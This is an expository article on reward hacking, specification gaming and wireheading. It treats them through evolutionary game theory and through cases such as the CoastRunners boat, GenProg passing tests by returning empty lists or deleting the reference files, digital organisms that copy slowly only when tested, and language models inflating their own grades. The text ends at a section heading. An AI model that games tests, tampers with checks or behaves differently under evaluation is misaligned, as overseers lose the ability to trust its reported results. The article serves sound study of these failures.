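# Persistence of reward-exploiting behaviour under selection and in reinforcement learning

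## What it means to exploit a reward, and what selection without planning is

A learning system exploits its reward when it earns a high score without doing what the people who chose the score wanted. This can often be explained without planning. The system tried many things, and training strengthened whatever scored well, including the use of a loophole. People tend to describe such cases as cunning, as though the system had spotted the loophole and worked out how to use it. How much can be explained without planning matters for AI safety, because a fault that needs no planning could appear in systems too simple to plan, and without anyone prompting it.

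The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a program that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. People who play the game try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress round the course. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would have raced well. The program found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing after being knocked over. It steered the boat in a wide circle there, timed to hit each target just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing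 the course in the normal way.

Finishing the race was the *intended goal*, meaning what the designer wants, whether or not anyone measures it. The points were the *proxy score*, the measured quantity that determines which behaviour training strengthens. Circling the lagoon was an *exploit*, a strategy that earns a high proxy score without serving the intended goal.

Nobody can tell from the reward function alone whether it has an exploit, because that also depends on the map. Awarding points for targets is a sensible way to draw a boat along a course if the targets don't reappear. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that with slightly different target positions, or no lagoon, the program would probably not have learned to go in circles.

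Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. It rests on the notion of a *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let P(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and G(π) the total it would earn on average if the reward captured the intended goal exactly. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

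P(π′) > P(π) and G(π′) < G(π).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score and makes the real result worse. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its score can never make the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who cares about all three equally. Suppose the robot earns a point for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other rooms. This proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the robot also earns a point for the bedroom, but still nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, because no choice with a higher score leaves fewer rooms clean.

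The second proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an average proxy score of 0.5 and cleans 1.5 rooms on average. If it switches to cleaning the attic 60 percent of the time and doing nothing else, its average proxy score rises to 0.6, but the average number of clean rooms falls to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

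The result is strong, but the property it concerns is weak, because a proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists anywhere, whatever path training takes. This includes pairs that nobody would worry about, such as one involving an elaborate and wonderful behaviour that scores badly and that training would never come across. As Skalse and colleagues put it, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) gives a narrower definition, in which a proxy tracks the goal within some ordinary range of behaviour and fails when optimisation pushes the system outside that range. This fits the boat rather well, since hitting targets and getting round the course plausibly go together among players who are trying to race, and the lagoon lies outside what such players do.

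### Specification gaming, reward hacking and wireheading

Writers use the terms for exploiting a reward loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms of reward hacking or closely related terms, though some of the differences are worth keeping.

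*Specification gaming*, the broadest term, means satisfying the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. Any kind of optimiser can do it, including evolved programs. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) include a human example, in which a student earns good homework marks by copying another student's answers.

*Reward hacking* is specification gaming in reinforcement learning, where the proxy score rises while performance on the intended goal falls. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking is hard, and the arm instead learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised that face. Usage has shifted as research has moved to language models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026)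 uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does once in use, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also applies "reward hacking" to trained models that get past an evaluation without doing the task.

*Wireheading* means raising reward by taking over the process that measures or delivers it. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. The rats pressed it compulsively and even forgot to eat and sleep (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). The boat did not wirehead, because the game counted its hits correctly, though hits were the wrong thing to count.

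Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced a very simple case in software. They trained two small language models on tasks that included one-sentence summaries of news articles, and in one condition each model's grade for its own work was its reward. On the summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, reward and accuracy were both near 0.20. Control over the reward explains only part of the inflated grades, because models whose self-grades had no effect on reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

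The boundary between wireheading and other ways of exploiting a reward is not sharp. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues study tampering with the reward process separately and leave out behaviour that only games the reward function. Skalse and colleagues consider that separation somewhat imprecise, because a designer could in principle write a reward function that forbids every form of tampering. An agent that still managed to tamper would then only be exploiting another gap in the reward function.

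### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by reward instead of by worked examples. The program starts with a policy, usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) determine how probable each action is in each situation. It draws an action at random according to those probabilities, and the environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward. After one or more steps, an update rule alters the parameters so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable and actions followed by less become less probable. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy. Methods that adjust the parameters directly in this way are called *policy gradient* methods.

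Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boat's policy stays on the course in 98 games out of 100 and turns into the lagoon to circle in the other two. Staying on the course earns 1,000 points per game and circling earns 1,200, so the average is 1,004. A game of circling beats the average by 196 points and a game of racing falls short of it by 4, so the update makes the turn into the lagoon more probable. The boat will then tend to circle in more than two of the next 100 games, which raises the average and leaves racing further below it. A real policy would have had to learn circling in stages, because entering the lagoon by chance isn't enough to learn when the targets return. Africa and Ting's language models learned by the same arithmetic. The reward for each answer, minus a running average of earlier rewards, set the direction and size of each update.

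The update in this example uses only rewards the program has already received. It includes no prediction of what the altered policy will do next and no representation of the intended goal, which exists only in the designers' minds.

Many reinforcement learning methods also train the program to estimate how much reward tends to follow a given situation. This is a kind of prediction, though the program builds it from past reward. Other methods give the program a model of its environment, so that it can simulate several courses of action and take the one with the best simulated result.

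### Selection and planning

*Selection without planning* keeps or strengthens variants based on the score they have already earned, without predicting consequences. *Planning* chooses actions by predicting their results before trying them. The two can look alike from outside. The forum post *Optimisation* compares bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic with a hacker who finds a way into a secure system. Both get past a defence, but only the hacker has some idea of where it is weak. The bacteria became resistant because the ones that happened to survive the drug left descendants.

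According to the same post, a planner keeps pursuing its aim in new surroundings, as far as its picture of the world is accurate, whereas behaviour shaped by selection generalises rather poorly outside the conditions that shaped it. On a new racecourse, a points-seeking planner will look for wherever targets reappear, while a boat that training has shaped to circle might turn left at the usual moment and hit a wall. Two systems with the same exploit and the same score can therefore behave quite differently elsewhere.

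Demski's *Selection vs Control* makes a related distinction. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on each and keep the best, while a controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt and must steer well the first time. This differs from the distinction between planning and selection without planning, because a controller may or may not plan. A thermostat is a controller that predicts nothing. A chess program is also a controller, since every move in a real game counts, but it picks each move by searching through many candidates, which is itself a kind of selection. The difference between planning and selection without planning is therefore the source of the scores, since a planner scores options inside a model of the world, while selection without planning can score them only by trying them in the world.

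Selection and planning can also occur together, because a process with no foresight can select things that have it. Natural selection, for example, produced people, who make plans. Everitt and colleagues leave open how much reasoning an agent needs before it can tamper with its reward, and borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension". A language model might instead find a loophole in a test by planning, and an update with no foresight might then select for that reasoning by making it more probable.

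### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that selection is enough runs as follows.

1. The proxy score differs from the intended goal. Amodei and colleagues trace the gap to general causes and not just to careless designers. A cleaning robot, for example, can only register the messes its sensors pick up, so a reward for seeing no mess also pays a robot that shuts its eyes.
2. Variation reaches an exploit without foresight. Random differences between variants, or between one sampled action and the next, are enough to produce it sooner or later.
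3. Selection favours the higher proxy score. Where the exploit outscores honest work, it becomes more common.
4. No stronger selection works against the exploit. Nothing else, such as a hidden cost or a designer who throws out the offending program, outweighs the advantage in score.
5. Reinforcement learning is selection in the relevant sense. An update to a neural network involves no population of rivals and no deaths, and one reader of *Optimisation* objected to the comparison on those grounds. The premise is that the likeness holds where exploits are concerned.

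If all of this is right, exploits arise and last in reinforcement learning without any planning. Amodei and colleagues had already claimed in 2016 that exploits last, writing that an agent which finds an easy way to high reward "won't be inclined to stop", but they offered no experiment in support. The word "inclined" suggests a motive, which premises 3 and 4 would make unnecessary.

The argument then takes a further step.

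6. Lasting exploits turn into wider misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues make this claim for language models: shortcuts that look harmless can generalise into deception and into the strategic gaming of human oversight.

Premise 6 could be false even if the other five are true, since a boat might circle its lagoon forever and do nothing worse. The earlier steps can also occur without the ones that follow. A boat that strays into the lagoon has found the exploit, but the exploit spreads only if circling scores higher than racing while circling is still rare and clumsy. It lasts only if circling is still rewarded after the designers have seen the boat catch fire and had the chance to change the score.

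## When a higher-scoring exploit spreads, and when it is stable

Premise 3 is that selection makes an exploit more common wherever it outscores honest work. We can work out when this is true using evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that models how competing strategies become more or less common in a population. In this theory, a strategy is what an individual does, and its score determines how many copies of it the next generation contains.

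### Growth from a rare start

Suppose exploiters make up a share p of a population and honest types make up the rest. Let w_E be the exploiters' score and w_H the honest score, so that the average score is w̄ = p·w_E + (1 − p)·w_H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the standard rule for the shares in the next generation:

p′ = p·w_E / w̄ and 1 − p′ = (1 − p)·w_H / w̄.

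Dividing the first equation by the second removes the average:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [w_E / w_H].

Each generation therefore multiplies the odds of exploiter to honest type by the ratio of their scores, and a small advantage compounds like interest.

Scores of 1.2 for exploiters and 1.0 for racers have the same ratio as the invented 1,200 points for circling the lagoon and 1,000 for racing. If one individual in 1,000 is initially an exploiter, the odds of exploiters to racers start at 1 to 999 and reach 1.2^t to 999 after t generations. Exploiters make up half the population when 1.2^t = 999, so t = ln 999 / ln 1.2, or about 38 generations.

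| Generation | Exploiters' share | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.001 |
| 20 | 3.7% | 1.007 |
| 30 | 19% | 1.038 |
| 38 | 51% | 1.101 |
| 50 | 90% | 1.180 |
| 76 | 99.9% | 1.200 |

Exploiters stay rare for a long time. A random sample of 100 individuals in generation 10 would probably contain none, but by generation 50 nine in ten individuals would be exploiters. The size of their advantage affects only how fast they spread. With scores of 1.02 and 1.0, exploiters still take over, but they need about 349 generations to reach half the population. The average proxy score rises throughout, even as honest work disappears, so a designer who watches only that score sees steady improvement.

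When the shares change only slightly from one generation to the next, a smooth version of the rule is easier to work with. This is the *replicator equation*, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978:

dp/dt = p·(w_E − w̄).

A type's share grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the population average. Some versions also divide by w̄, which changes the speed but not the direction. With two types, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(w_E − w_H), so whichever type currently scores higher gains share.

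The replicator equation doesn't require births or deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Schlag in which each player compares their last payoff with that of a randomly chosen player. If the other player did better, they switch to that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A population that imitates in this way also follows the replicator equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that some simple reinforcement learning rules do too when their learning steps are very small.

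A rare strategy *invades* a population if it becomes more common, which usually happens when one copy leads, on average, to more than one copy. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) derived a condition of this kind for exploits that coding agents pick up from one another's programs, in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The exploit's share of the accepted programs grows from a low level if a propagation factor exceeds 1 and shrinks if the factor is below 1. Agents that solve more tasks honestly lower the factor, because their programs dilute the exploits in the pool that the next agents copy from.

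### Loss by chance

The figure of 38 generations applies to a population so large that luck averages out. In a population of 1,000, one exploiter in 1,000 is a single individual, which may by chance leave no copies, whatever its average score.

Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, describes how the geneticist R. A. Fisher first worked on this problem and J. B. S. Haldane then extended his treatment. Suppose a new mutant leaves m offspring on average, in a population where everyone else leaves one. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for a count that results from many small independent chances. Let x be the probability that the mutant's line eventually dies out. If the mutant has k offspring, all k of their lines must die out too, which has probability x^k. Averaging this over the Poisson probabilities for k gives

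x = e^(m(x − 1)).

For m = 1.2 the solution below 1 is x ≈ 0.69, so the line of a single mutant with a 20 percent advantage still dies out about 69 percent of the time. Most of these extinctions happen early. The chance of leaving no offspring in the first generation is e^(−1.2), or 30 percent, and about half of such lines are gone by the third generation.

Haldane found that a mutant with a small advantage s survives with probability of about 2s, or 20 percent for a 10 percent advantage. Charlesworth remarks that the 80 percent chance of loss often surprises students. The approximation is less accurate for larger advantages. At s = 0.2 it gives 40 percent, but the true figure is 31 percent. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) proves that the extinction probability always lies between 2/m − 1 and 1/m², where m is the mean number of offspring.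 For m = 1.2, these bounds are 0.667 and 0.694.

The risk of losing a good exploit by chance also grows when reproduction depends more on luck. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general form of the rule, in which the survival chance is about 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. If a few lucky individuals produce most of the next generation, that variance is high, and a good exploit is more likely to vanish than under the Poisson model.

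Chance loss makes it uncertain which exploit takes hold and when, but it gives little protection if the same exploit keeps appearing. With a 31 percent survival rate, it takes about three separate arrivals on average for one to last, and the chance that ten all die out is about 2 percent. Different populations may also reach different solutions under the same selection pressure. Charlesworth's example is malaria, to which human populations have evolved resistance through several independent genetic changes.

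Once an exploit has many copies, the risk of losing it by chance is negligible. In a population of a million, a frequency of one in 1,000 means 1,000 exploiters, so the calculation that gave 38 generations is very accurate.

### When a common exploit resists invasion

An exploit that has taken over might still be displaced by a rare alternative. John Maynard Smith and George Price addressed this in a 1973 paper on animal conflict with the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once it is common. Maynard Smith credited Price with the underlying idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

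Write u(A, B) for the score of strategy A when it meets strategy B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M,

1. u(S, S) ≥ u(M, S), and
2. if u(S, S) = u(M, S), then u(S, M) > u(M, M).

While M is rare, nearly every individual meets S, so the comparison in condition 1 determines whether M can spread unless the two scores are equal. If they are equal, the occasional meetings with M determine the outcome, and S must score higher in those than M does against itself. The replicator equation supports this definition, since Garrido-Merchán shows that a population at an evolutionarily stable strategy returns to it after any small enough disturbance.

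How the conditions apply to an exploit depends on whether its score changes as it becomes common.

**A fixed advantage.** The boat earns the same points for circling no matter what other boats do. If the exploit always scores 1.2 and honest work always scores 1.0, the exploit satisfies condition 1 and honest work fails it. The exploit spreads from any starting share, and honest work can't then displace it. A theorem Akin proved in 1980 extends this to games with many strategies. If one strategy scores higher than another against every possible opponent, the replicator equation eventually eliminates the lower-scoring one, provided every strategy is present at the start. The advantage can vary in size as long as it never disappears.

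**Some exploits score well only while they are rare.** A student who copies homework gets good marks while most classmates do their own, but if everybody copies, there is nothing worth copying. Biologists call this frequency dependence, because a strategy's score depends on how common it is. Charlesworth mentions that Fisher used it to explain mimicry. A harmless butterfly that looks poisonous is safe from birds while most butterflies with its pattern are poisonous. As mimics multiply, birds learn that butterflies with the pattern are often good to eat.

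Maynard Smith and Price's Hawk–Dove game is the standard model. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it's injured or its opponent retreats, a dove retreats from any fight, and an injured animal loses C. With Garrido-Merchán's values of V = 2 and C = 4, two hawks get −1 each on average, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets nothing. Each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, so neither pure strategy is stable. If a fraction h of the population plays hawk, a hawk gets 2 − 3h on average and a dove gets 1 − h, which are equal at h = 1/2.

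This mixture is stable by condition 2. Let S play hawk half the time, and let M play hawk with some other probability h. Both strategies earn 0.5 against S, so condition 1 gives a tie. Against M, S earns 1.5 − 2h and M earns 1 − 2h². The difference is 2(h − 1/2)², which is positive unless h is exactly 1/2, so S meets condition 2 against every alternative. Hawks therefore spread when rare but stop increasing at half the population. The average payoff then stays at 0.5, half of what a population of doves would earn.

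In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for the cooperator. Here, defection is the exploit. A rare defector among cooperators scores 5 against their 3, so defection spreads. Once everyone defects, each player scores 1 instead of the 3 they got from cooperating. But a rare cooperator would score 0 against their 1, so defection satisfies condition 1 and is evolutionarily stable.

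If defectors form a share p of the population, the average payoff is 3 − p − p², which falls as p rises. Starting from one defector in 1,000, with payoffs as the scores, defectors pass half the population in the fourteenth generation and reach 99 percent by the seventeenth. By then the average payoff has dropped from nearly 3 to about 1. Defection spreads at every step because defectors score higher than the cooperators around them, and it would do so even if everyone's score were falling towards zero.

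The average proxy score can rise or fall as an exploit spreads, which affects how one might detect it. The average rises when the exploit has a fixed advantage, but falls in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Selection favours individuals that score higher than others, and this does not always raise the average score.

An exploit can also be stable but unable to spread when rare. Suppose individuals grade one another in pairs, and the exploit is for both partners to inflate the marks. Honest graders score 3 whatever their partner does, two inflators score 4 each, and an inflator with an honest partner scores only 1. (These are the payoffs of the stag hunt, another standard game that Garrido-Merchán analyses.) If inflators form a share p of the population, they score 1 + 3p on average, which exceeds 3 only when p is above two-thirds. One inflator in 1,000 therefore won't spread, but a population of inflators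 is stable. Whether such an exploit becomes common depends on whether something other than selection on its score can first raise its share above two-thirds.

### What stops an exploit with a higher score

An exploit can have a higher score and still lose if it copies badly. Every copying process makes errors, and an error that breaks an exploit removes it from the exploiters' next generation. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, reduce the problem to two types. Type 1 scores w₁, and a fraction μ₁ of its offspring turn into type 2. Type 2 scores w₂ and loses a fraction μ₂ of its own offspring, which die. Type 1 disappears when

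w₁(1 − μ₁) < w₂(1 − μ₂).

Suppose the exploit scores 1.2, while honest work scores 1.0 and is always copied faithfully. The exploit disappears when more than one in six of its copies is unfaithful, because 1.2 times the fraction of faithful copies is then below 1.0.

The exploiters' share of the population, p, falls gradually as more of their offspring turn honest. If a fraction μ of their offspring do so, the two types balance when 1.2(1 − μ) equals the average score of 1 + 0.2p, which gives p = 1 − 6μ. Exploiters therefore make up 70 percent of the population when the error rate μ is 5 percent, 40 percent when it is 10 percent, and none when it is 16.7 percent.

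This mechanism mostly works against complicated exploits. If an exploit needs n separate parts and each copies correctly 99 percent of the time, the fraction of faithful copies is 0.99^n. Multiplied by 1.2, this is above 1 for 18 parts and below 1 for 19. An exploit that works in many slightly different versions is affected much less, because it still works after most copying errors. Manfred Eigen, who described the threshold in 1971, presented it as a limit on how much information a genome can hold at a given error rate.

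*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* notes that the threshold, unlike chance loss, applies even in an infinite population. It adds that whether a threshold exists depends on how scores vary across the possible types, which many treatments ignore. The threshold is also less sharp if honest types occasionally turn into exploiters. Bull and colleagues show that the exploit then never vanishes completely, though it may stay very rare.

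If an exploit and honest work score exactly the same, selection leaves the odds between them unchanged each generation, but in a finite population their shares drift at random. A single new mutant with no advantage has about a 2 percent chance of lasting 100 generations, by Fisher's estimate, but those that do last have about 50 copies on average.

Drift among honest types can make a population easier to exploit, even when those types score equally. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading one another's code. CooperateBot always cooperates, while DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. They earn the same payoff when they meet, so selection doesn't favour either while everyone cooperates. But defecting programs can invade a population of CooperateBots, whereas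 no program in the paper's library of eight scores better than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots. A population of DupocBots could therefore drift towards CooperateBots while its scores stay the same, and become open to an exploit it would previously have resisted.

The calculations so far also assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* notes that both evolutionary stability and the replicator equation rest on an infinite population with random encounters. In the early 1990s, Nowak and May dropped the assumption of random encounters by putting players on a square grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma only with its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces three cases. When a defector earned 2.8 against a cooperator and two cooperators earned 1.1 each, defectors filled the grid in six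 generations. When the defector's payoff was only 1.2, cooperators and defectors persisted together in a cycle between two patterns. When the two payoffs were 1.61 and 1.01, regions of the grid kept switching between cooperation and defection, and no stable pattern formed. Defection beats cooperation against any single opponent in all three cases, but cooperators survived in two of them because they formed clusters and mostly met one another.

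Finally, a population can destroy what it lives on, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (Schuster, Foxall and colleagues, 2017) proves that this must happen in a model of bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel that receives fresh nutrient at a steady rate while its contents wash out. The bacteria can't eat the nutrient until an enzyme has broken it down. Cooperators use a fraction q of their food to grow and the rest to make the enzyme. Cheaters make no enzyme and use all their food to grow. If F is the growth rate that the available food allows and D is the washout rate, cooperators grow at the rate qF − D and cheaters at F − D.

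Cheaters multiply faster than cooperators whenever there is any food, so the ratio of cheaters to cooperators can only rise. Eventually there are too few cooperators to maintain the enzyme supply, the food runs out, and both types wash away. Schuster and colleagues proved that this happens however few cheaters there are at the start. Without cheaters, the cooperators can survive indefinitely if conditions suit them and they start with enough enzyme or digested food.

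The replicator equation alone cannot show this outcome, because it tracks shares and not numbers. It would show the cheaters' share approaching 100 percent even as the population collapsed. Evolutionary suicide is common in models, but *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life-history intraguild predation systems* notes that it has received little attention from experimenters. Schuster and colleagues cite a few experiments in which cheating bacteria did bring a population down, and many more in which cooperation survived, for example because the bacteria were not well mixed. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions large body size in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants as possible cases, over longer timescales, of selection favouring a trait that makes the species more likely to go extinct.

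An exploit can end this way only if its score depends on something the exploiters use up. The copying student needs classmates who do the work, but the boat can keep scoring because the targets in the lagoon reappear after it hits them.

### What stability leaves open

Whether an exploit is evolutionarily stable depends only on proxy scores, not on what the designer wanted, so a stable exploit may be harmless or disastrous.

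The stability of a strategy also does not show that a population will reach it. Some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy, and the simplest is rock-paper-scissors. When Garrido-Merchán simulated it with the replicator equation, the shares of the three strategies followed a closed loop. Even when a stable strategy exists, it can't take over if nobody plays it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperators never changes under the replicator equation, because the equation can only change the shares of types that already exist. A single defector would end this unless it was lost by chance, but something other than selection has to introduce that defector.

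When a game can settle into more than one state, the starting mixture can determine which one it reaches. In the experiment with programs that read one another's code, universal defection is an equilibrium, meaning that no program can do better by changing on its own. But every simulated population drawn at random from the library of eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5 percent of those drawn from a larger library of ten.

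A change of scoring can also undo a stable exploit, because stability depends on the scoring rule as well as the exploit. Suppose exploiters have reached 99.9 percent of the population and the designer cuts their score from 1.2 to 0.9, leaving honest work at 1.0. The ratio of exploiters to honest types then shrinks by a tenth each generation, and honest types are back to half the population after about 66 generations. This recovery requires some honest types to have survived. The replicator equation never reduces a share to zero in a finite time, but real populations are finite, and in a population of 500 a share of 0.1 percent is half an individual. If the last honest type has already gone, the whole population will keep exploiting under the new scoring until someone or something reintroduces honest types.

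## Programs that evolved to exploit their scoring

The replicator equation describes how an exploit spreads once some individual has it, but not how the first one arises. Premise 2 is that variation without foresight is enough to produce it. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly by accident, with *evolutionary algorithms*, which breed programs or designs. The algorithm scores each member of a population with a *fitness function*, which serves as the proxy score. It copies the members with the best scores, makes small random changes to the copies, sometimes combines two of them, and scores the results. Nothing in this loop predicts what a change will do, so planning can't be the cause of any exploits that appear.

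*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about evolutionary searches from the people who ran them. Many describe exploits of the scoring.

### Falling instead of walking

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks that turned their joints. Bodies and networks evolved together, typically in populations of about 300. The best-scoring fifth survived each generation, and their offspring replaced the rest.

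Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, so his fitness function measured each creature's average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

Random changes reached falling before walking because a slightly taller body falls slightly further, so each small change improves the score, whereas walking needs several joints to move in the right order. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome. They also describe two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution needs a delicate balance between the wheels, and very few control settings produce it. Many of the evolved robots instead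 spun their way towards the light, a legitimate solution that a huge range of settings produces. Random variation tends to reach behaviour that many different settings produce, whether or not the designer had it in mind.

Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the test began. The simulation ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled, and only then measured its speed. Creatures could no longer score by falling, and later runs produced ones that shuffled, hobbled, crawled like inchworms and hopped.

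Peter Krcah had more trouble when he later bred creatures to jump. His first fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. A tower that stood still would now score nothing, but some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times better than before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they scored by kicking off, falling head first and swinging the foot of the pole, which was the block being measured, into the air.

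### Passing the tests without fixing the program

The tool GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes random edits to the program and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Versions that pass more tests leave more offspring. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GenProg demonstrated that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

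MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed every test because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Writing more tests led to a better fix, according to Weimer's keynote slides, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). A check that every number in the input also appears in the output would rule out the empty list.

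Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, describes a similar case from its early days, in which a web server had a security hole in the feature that receives data from users. Given five tests of normal behaviour, GenProg closed the hole by removing the feature. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a high-quality repair. Weimer advises people who write tests to ask whether they could be passed by a program that is empty, runs forever or always crashes. GenProg had produced examples of each kind, including programs that slept forever, which kept them under a limit on processor time.

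In another set of experiments, the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were still clearly broken. One program had deleted the text files, and with nothing to compare against, the test code gave a perfect score to that program and all the others.

The sorting program that returned an empty list passed tests that its rivals failed, so it left more offspring than they did. The program that deleted the files had no such advantage, because it raised its rivals' scores as much as its own. The ratio of exploiters' scores to everyone else's was therefore 1, and deletion could become more common only by drift. Selection had stopped, because every program had a perfect score and a correct one had no advantage over a broken one. The average proxy score still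 reached its maximum, which could be mistaken for the spread of a much better program.

Weimer describes the exploit slightly differently, as deleting the file and then outputting nothing. If the test accepted only empty output once the file was gone, programs that printed nothing would have scored higher than programs that still printed something. A program that deleted the file would still have had no advantage over one that printed nothing and left the file alone.

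The empty-list exploit lasts because offspring inherit it, while the deletion exploit lasts because the files stay deleted even if the program that deleted them leaves no offspring. Restoring the files would make the scores meaningful only until another program deleted them, so a lasting fix has to prevent deletion. Lehman and colleagues report that in all the GenProg cases, changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs.

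### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. They have no separate fitness function, because organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Performing certain computing tasks makes an organism's code run faster, so it also copies itself faster.

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. He wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks from the benefit of being robust to mutations, so he tried to keep the population's copying rate from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rate measured in the test served as a proxy for the mutant's copying rate in the population.

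Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs while copying quickly everywhere else.

Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but the organisms didn't need to know anything about the test. The test itself selected for organisms that copied themselves slowly during it, because the system deleted every mutant it measured as fast. A mutation that happened to make copying depend on the inputs would let a fast organism pass, and its descendants would then outnumber the slow ones.

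Ofria first gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as in the normal environment, so that organisms could not recognise the test by its inputs. This helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks randomly, only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow during the test. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so one that passed could multiply at its faster average rate until the next mutation in its line. As an invented example, if the test removes half of the organisms with such a trait and the rest multiply 5 percent faster per generation than their rivals, they make up the loss in 15 generations, since 1.05^15 is a little over 2.

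The second repair worked. Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism, during its life, that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. His earlier tests had sampled behaviour at one moment, so an organism could behave differently during the rest of its life. Similarly, changing the reward for a trained model may hide an exploit instead of removing it.

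### Two heuristics in EURISKO

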